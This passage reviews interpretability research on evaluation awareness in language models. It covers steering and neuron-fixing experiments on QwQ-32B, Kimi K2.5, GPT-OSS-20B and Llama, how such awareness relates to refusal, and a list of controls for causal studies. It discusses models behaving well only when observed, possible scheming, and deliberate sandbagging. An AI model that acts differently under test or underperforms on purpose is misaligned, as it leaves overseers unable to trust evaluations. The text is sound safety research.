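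Experiments on Kimi K2.5 suggest this happens in practice. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering strategies from the Claude system cards, and only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred to Kimi. Steering with that contrast changed awareness and harmfulness together. Steering with a newly designed direction could raise or lower awareness, but harmfulness fell at every strength. If more awareness simply meant less harmfulness, lowering awareness should have increased harmfulness.

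In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different overlap when they asked whether models that behave well only under observation are scheming to protect their goals or trying to please researchers. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they selected some features that were active on prompts about what evaluators want and others that were active on prompts about getting caught. They then tested whether steering along these features helped the model distinguish text written in the style of AI researchers from ordinary writing. They treated the model's use of type hints as the sign that it suspected an evaluation.

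Both kinds of feature raised this measure of evaluation awareness by similar amounts, so an increase does not show which of the two motives the features represent. Each set of features came from only five prompts per concept, so some features may capture something more general, such as talk about assessment. Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot separate the two explanations inside the model, and they do not claim to have ruled out scheming.

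A direction can also detect test framing without driving the behaviour that worries researchers. A small independent study of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct examined sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The study's direction separated evaluation from deployment wording fairly well on new phrasings (a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance). But steering along it across the full range at the main layer, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, changed accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and 24 random directions often did as much.

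At a later layer, steering changed accuracy by 11.3 points, but steering in random directions changed it by at least as much. The null result at the main layer can't be generalized to sandbagging as a whole, because the study tested one model, told it to sandbag, and steered it so weakly that its output on harmless prompts barely changed.

### The neurons behind the remarks

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined the overlap in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They use "neuron" to mean a single number inside a layer, together with a fixed direction that the layer scales by that number and adds to the model's activations. QwQ-32B has about 1.77 million neurons.

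Feng and colleagues had the model attempt 176 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark five times each. A second model marked the sentences in the first model's reasoning where it suspected a test. For every neuron, the researchers compared its average activation in those sentences with its average in the rest of the same reasoning, and divided the difference by the neuron's typical variation. They selected the top 1,000 to 30,000 neurons by the size of this figure. Comparing sentences from the same runs removes many differences between tasks. Explicit refusals also had little chance to affect the selection, since only 3 of the 147 marked sentences contained one.

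Throughout the prompt and the answer, they fixed each selected neuron at its average activation from the unmarked reasoning. As a control, they fixed equal numbers of random neurons in the same layers at their own averages, excluding the 50,000 highest-ranked neurons. They repeated the selection and intervention in three versions of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Across several benchmarks, these models initially mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 percent of runs. Holding 5,000 selected neurons at fixed values reduced this to at most 1.4 percent, while doing the same to random neurons had little effect, so the selected neurons clearly help to produce these remarks. Scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests did not fall much, although these checks used only 100 questions per test and two repetitions.

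It is less clear that these neurons represent the situation. Of 20 high-ranking neurons that Feng and colleagues inspected, nine mostly made words such as "test" more likely, so some may only help the model write those words. A separate probe gives some evidence of a deeper effect. Before the model had written any reasoning, fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered the probe's test score by 1.98, while fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the drop could therefore be a general effect of disturbing so many neurons.

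### Refusal without the remarks

Fixing the selected neurons in QwQ-32B also made it refuse less. If the model's remarks about being tested had caused the refusals, losing those remarks would explain this. Feng and colleagues therefore looked at requests from the SorryBench benchmark for which the model had not mentioned a test either before or after the intervention. Fixing 30,000 selected neurons lowered refusal on these requests from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, compared with 54.5 percent when random neurons were fixed. These runs had no remarks to remove, so the selected neurons must influence refusal in some other way.

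They selected these runs partly by what the model wrote, which can bias a comparison, but here the bias probably works against their result. The model refused in more than 90 percent of unmodified runs with a remark. If the same reasoning tends to produce both remarks and refusals, excluding runs with a remark lowers the refusal rate before the intervention and makes a later fall harder to detect.

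The opposite separation also occurred. Fixing only 1,000 neurons greatly reduced the remarks on AgentHarm but left refusal close to its original level.

Feng and colleagues then tested whether the neurons also contribute to the model's tendency to refuse. At each layer, they computed a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it usually refused and on prompts it usually answered. Selected neurons were four to six times as likely as random ones to be strongly aligned with this direction, but only a small minority were. In a set of 30,000 selected neurons, 111 were strongly aligned.

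They then repeated the intervention without letting it change the refusal component. If fixing the neurons changes a layer's output by −2 along the refusal direction and −3 along another direction, the new version cancels the −2 and keeps the −3. The remarks remained rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned.

For comparison, they also steered QwQ-32B with the 16 prompt pairs from Hua, Qin and colleagues. On AgentHarm, refusal fell from 31.0 to 23.1 percent, while mentions of a test fell only from 14.0 to 11.0 percent. If steering added no mentions, and each lost mention meant one fewer refusal, the lost mentions would explain about 3 of the 7.9 points by which refusal fell.

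These results conflict with those of Abdelnabi and Salem for the same model, QwQ-32B. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the model carried out fewer harmful tasks when they suppressed its awareness, whereas Feng and colleagues found that it refused fewer. The effect of awareness may depend on the task, or at least one of the two interventions may have changed behaviour through something other than awareness. The model's stated remarks cannot settle which explanation is right, because both interventions suppressed them.

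### Testing the split into three routes

Feng and colleagues divide the fall in refusal among three routes: the missing remarks, weaker unverbalized awareness, and the loss of the refusal component. They compare three refusal rates for QwQ-32B on SorryBench: 59.7 percent without intervention, 54.0 percent with 10,000 neurons fixed, and 57.3 percent with those neurons fixed but the refusal component kept.

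They attribute the change from C to B to the refusal component. They attribute the change from A to C to the missing text if the run under A contained a remark, and otherwise to unverbalized awareness and any other internal changes. The table gives the shares with 95 percent intervals.

| Neurons fixed | Change in refusal | Missing remarks | Other internal changes | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
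| 5,000 | −3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | −5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | −9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

Dividing the runs by whether a remark appeared can give misleading results, because A and C are separate random draws. Suppose the model makes a remark in 20 percent of runs, and refuses in 90 percent of those and 50 percent of the others, because one style of reasoning leads to both remarks and refusals. The overall refusal rate is 58 percent. Deleting the remarks and changing nothing else would leave that rate the same. But the calculation would attribute 0.2 × (58 − 90) = −6.4 points to the missing remarks and 0.8 × (58 − 50) = +6.4 points to other changes.

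This error makes the remarks seem more important than they are, so correcting it would strengthen the conclusion that they explain little. The error also lowers the middle share, so that share is not a safe upper limit on unverbalized awareness, although Feng and colleagues treat it as one. The remarks' share is also small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 unmodified runs contained one. It could be larger on a benchmark where half the runs contain one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that in a model organism, stating the awareness reinforced the change in behaviour.

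The share of the effect attributed to the refusal component depends on the order in which components are changed. Feng and colleagues measured what this component adds after everything else has changed. Suppose a model refuses whenever either its awareness or its refusal component is intact. Changing everything except the refusal component would have no effect, so the whole effect would be attributed to the refusal component, which is changed last. Yet removing only the refusal component would also have no effect. Testing this fourth condition would reveal the interaction.

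The calculation also assumes that the refusal direction contains no awareness. Feng and colleagues estimated this direction from prompts that the model refused or answered, and harmful prompts from benchmarks may look more like tests. If so, preserving the refusal component also preserved some awareness. The continued absence of remarks is only partly reassuring, and the probe comparisons did not include this version of the intervention. Conversely, a single refusal direction per layer may miss part of what produces refusal, which would then be counted among the other internal changes. Using one direction for all layers changed the shares from 57 and 48 percent to 35 and 55 percent.

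Even the preserved component can differ from M(0), its value in an untouched run, because the researchers recalculate it at each layer from activations that the intervention has already altered in earlier layers. The exact shares therefore deserve little weight. There is much stronger evidence that neurons in QwQ-32B involved in writing about tests also affect refusal in a way that doesn't depend on the writing. It is still unknown how much of the remaining effect is due to unverbalized awareness.

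### Controls for a convincing study

A researcher who wants to show that a model's representation of its situation caused its behaviour needs several controls, because each excludes a different explanation:

1. She should compare the chosen direction or neurons with many random ones of the same strength, in the same layers and at the same tokens. If she judges by rank alone, ten random directions cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09.

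2. She should also steer along likely rivals, such as caution, fiction, harm and refusal, and report how much each overlaps with the chosen direction. She can then remove the overlap and repeat the experiment.

3. She needs a manipulation check that does not rely on the model's remarks or on the direction itself. A probe built from different prompts could serve, along with probes for states that should not change.

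4. She should steer in both directions at several strengths. If harm rises or falls whichever way awareness moves, a simple effect of awareness is unlikely.

5. She should include requests that the model already treats as real. Steering towards deployment has little awareness left to remove there, so an equally large fall in refusal would point to a direct effect on behaviour.

6. She should test general ability and report every run, including garbled ones. The steering may determine which runs become garbled, so dropping them can bias the comparison in the same way as dropping people who fail a check.

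7. She should choose the layer, strength and direction on one set of prompts and test them on another. Anthropic tuned the strengths in its Sonnet 4.5 experiments partly to maximize visible effects, which is reasonable for exploration but makes the size of those effects hard to interpret.

8. She should check that the direction matters in ordinary runs. In 1,000 unsteered runs of the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, four of the features predicted misconduct among runs without a remark, but only weakly. A stronger test would replace the activation along the direction with its value from a run without the cue. That keeps this part of the model's state at a value it really takes, and measures how much of the cue's effect passes through the direction.
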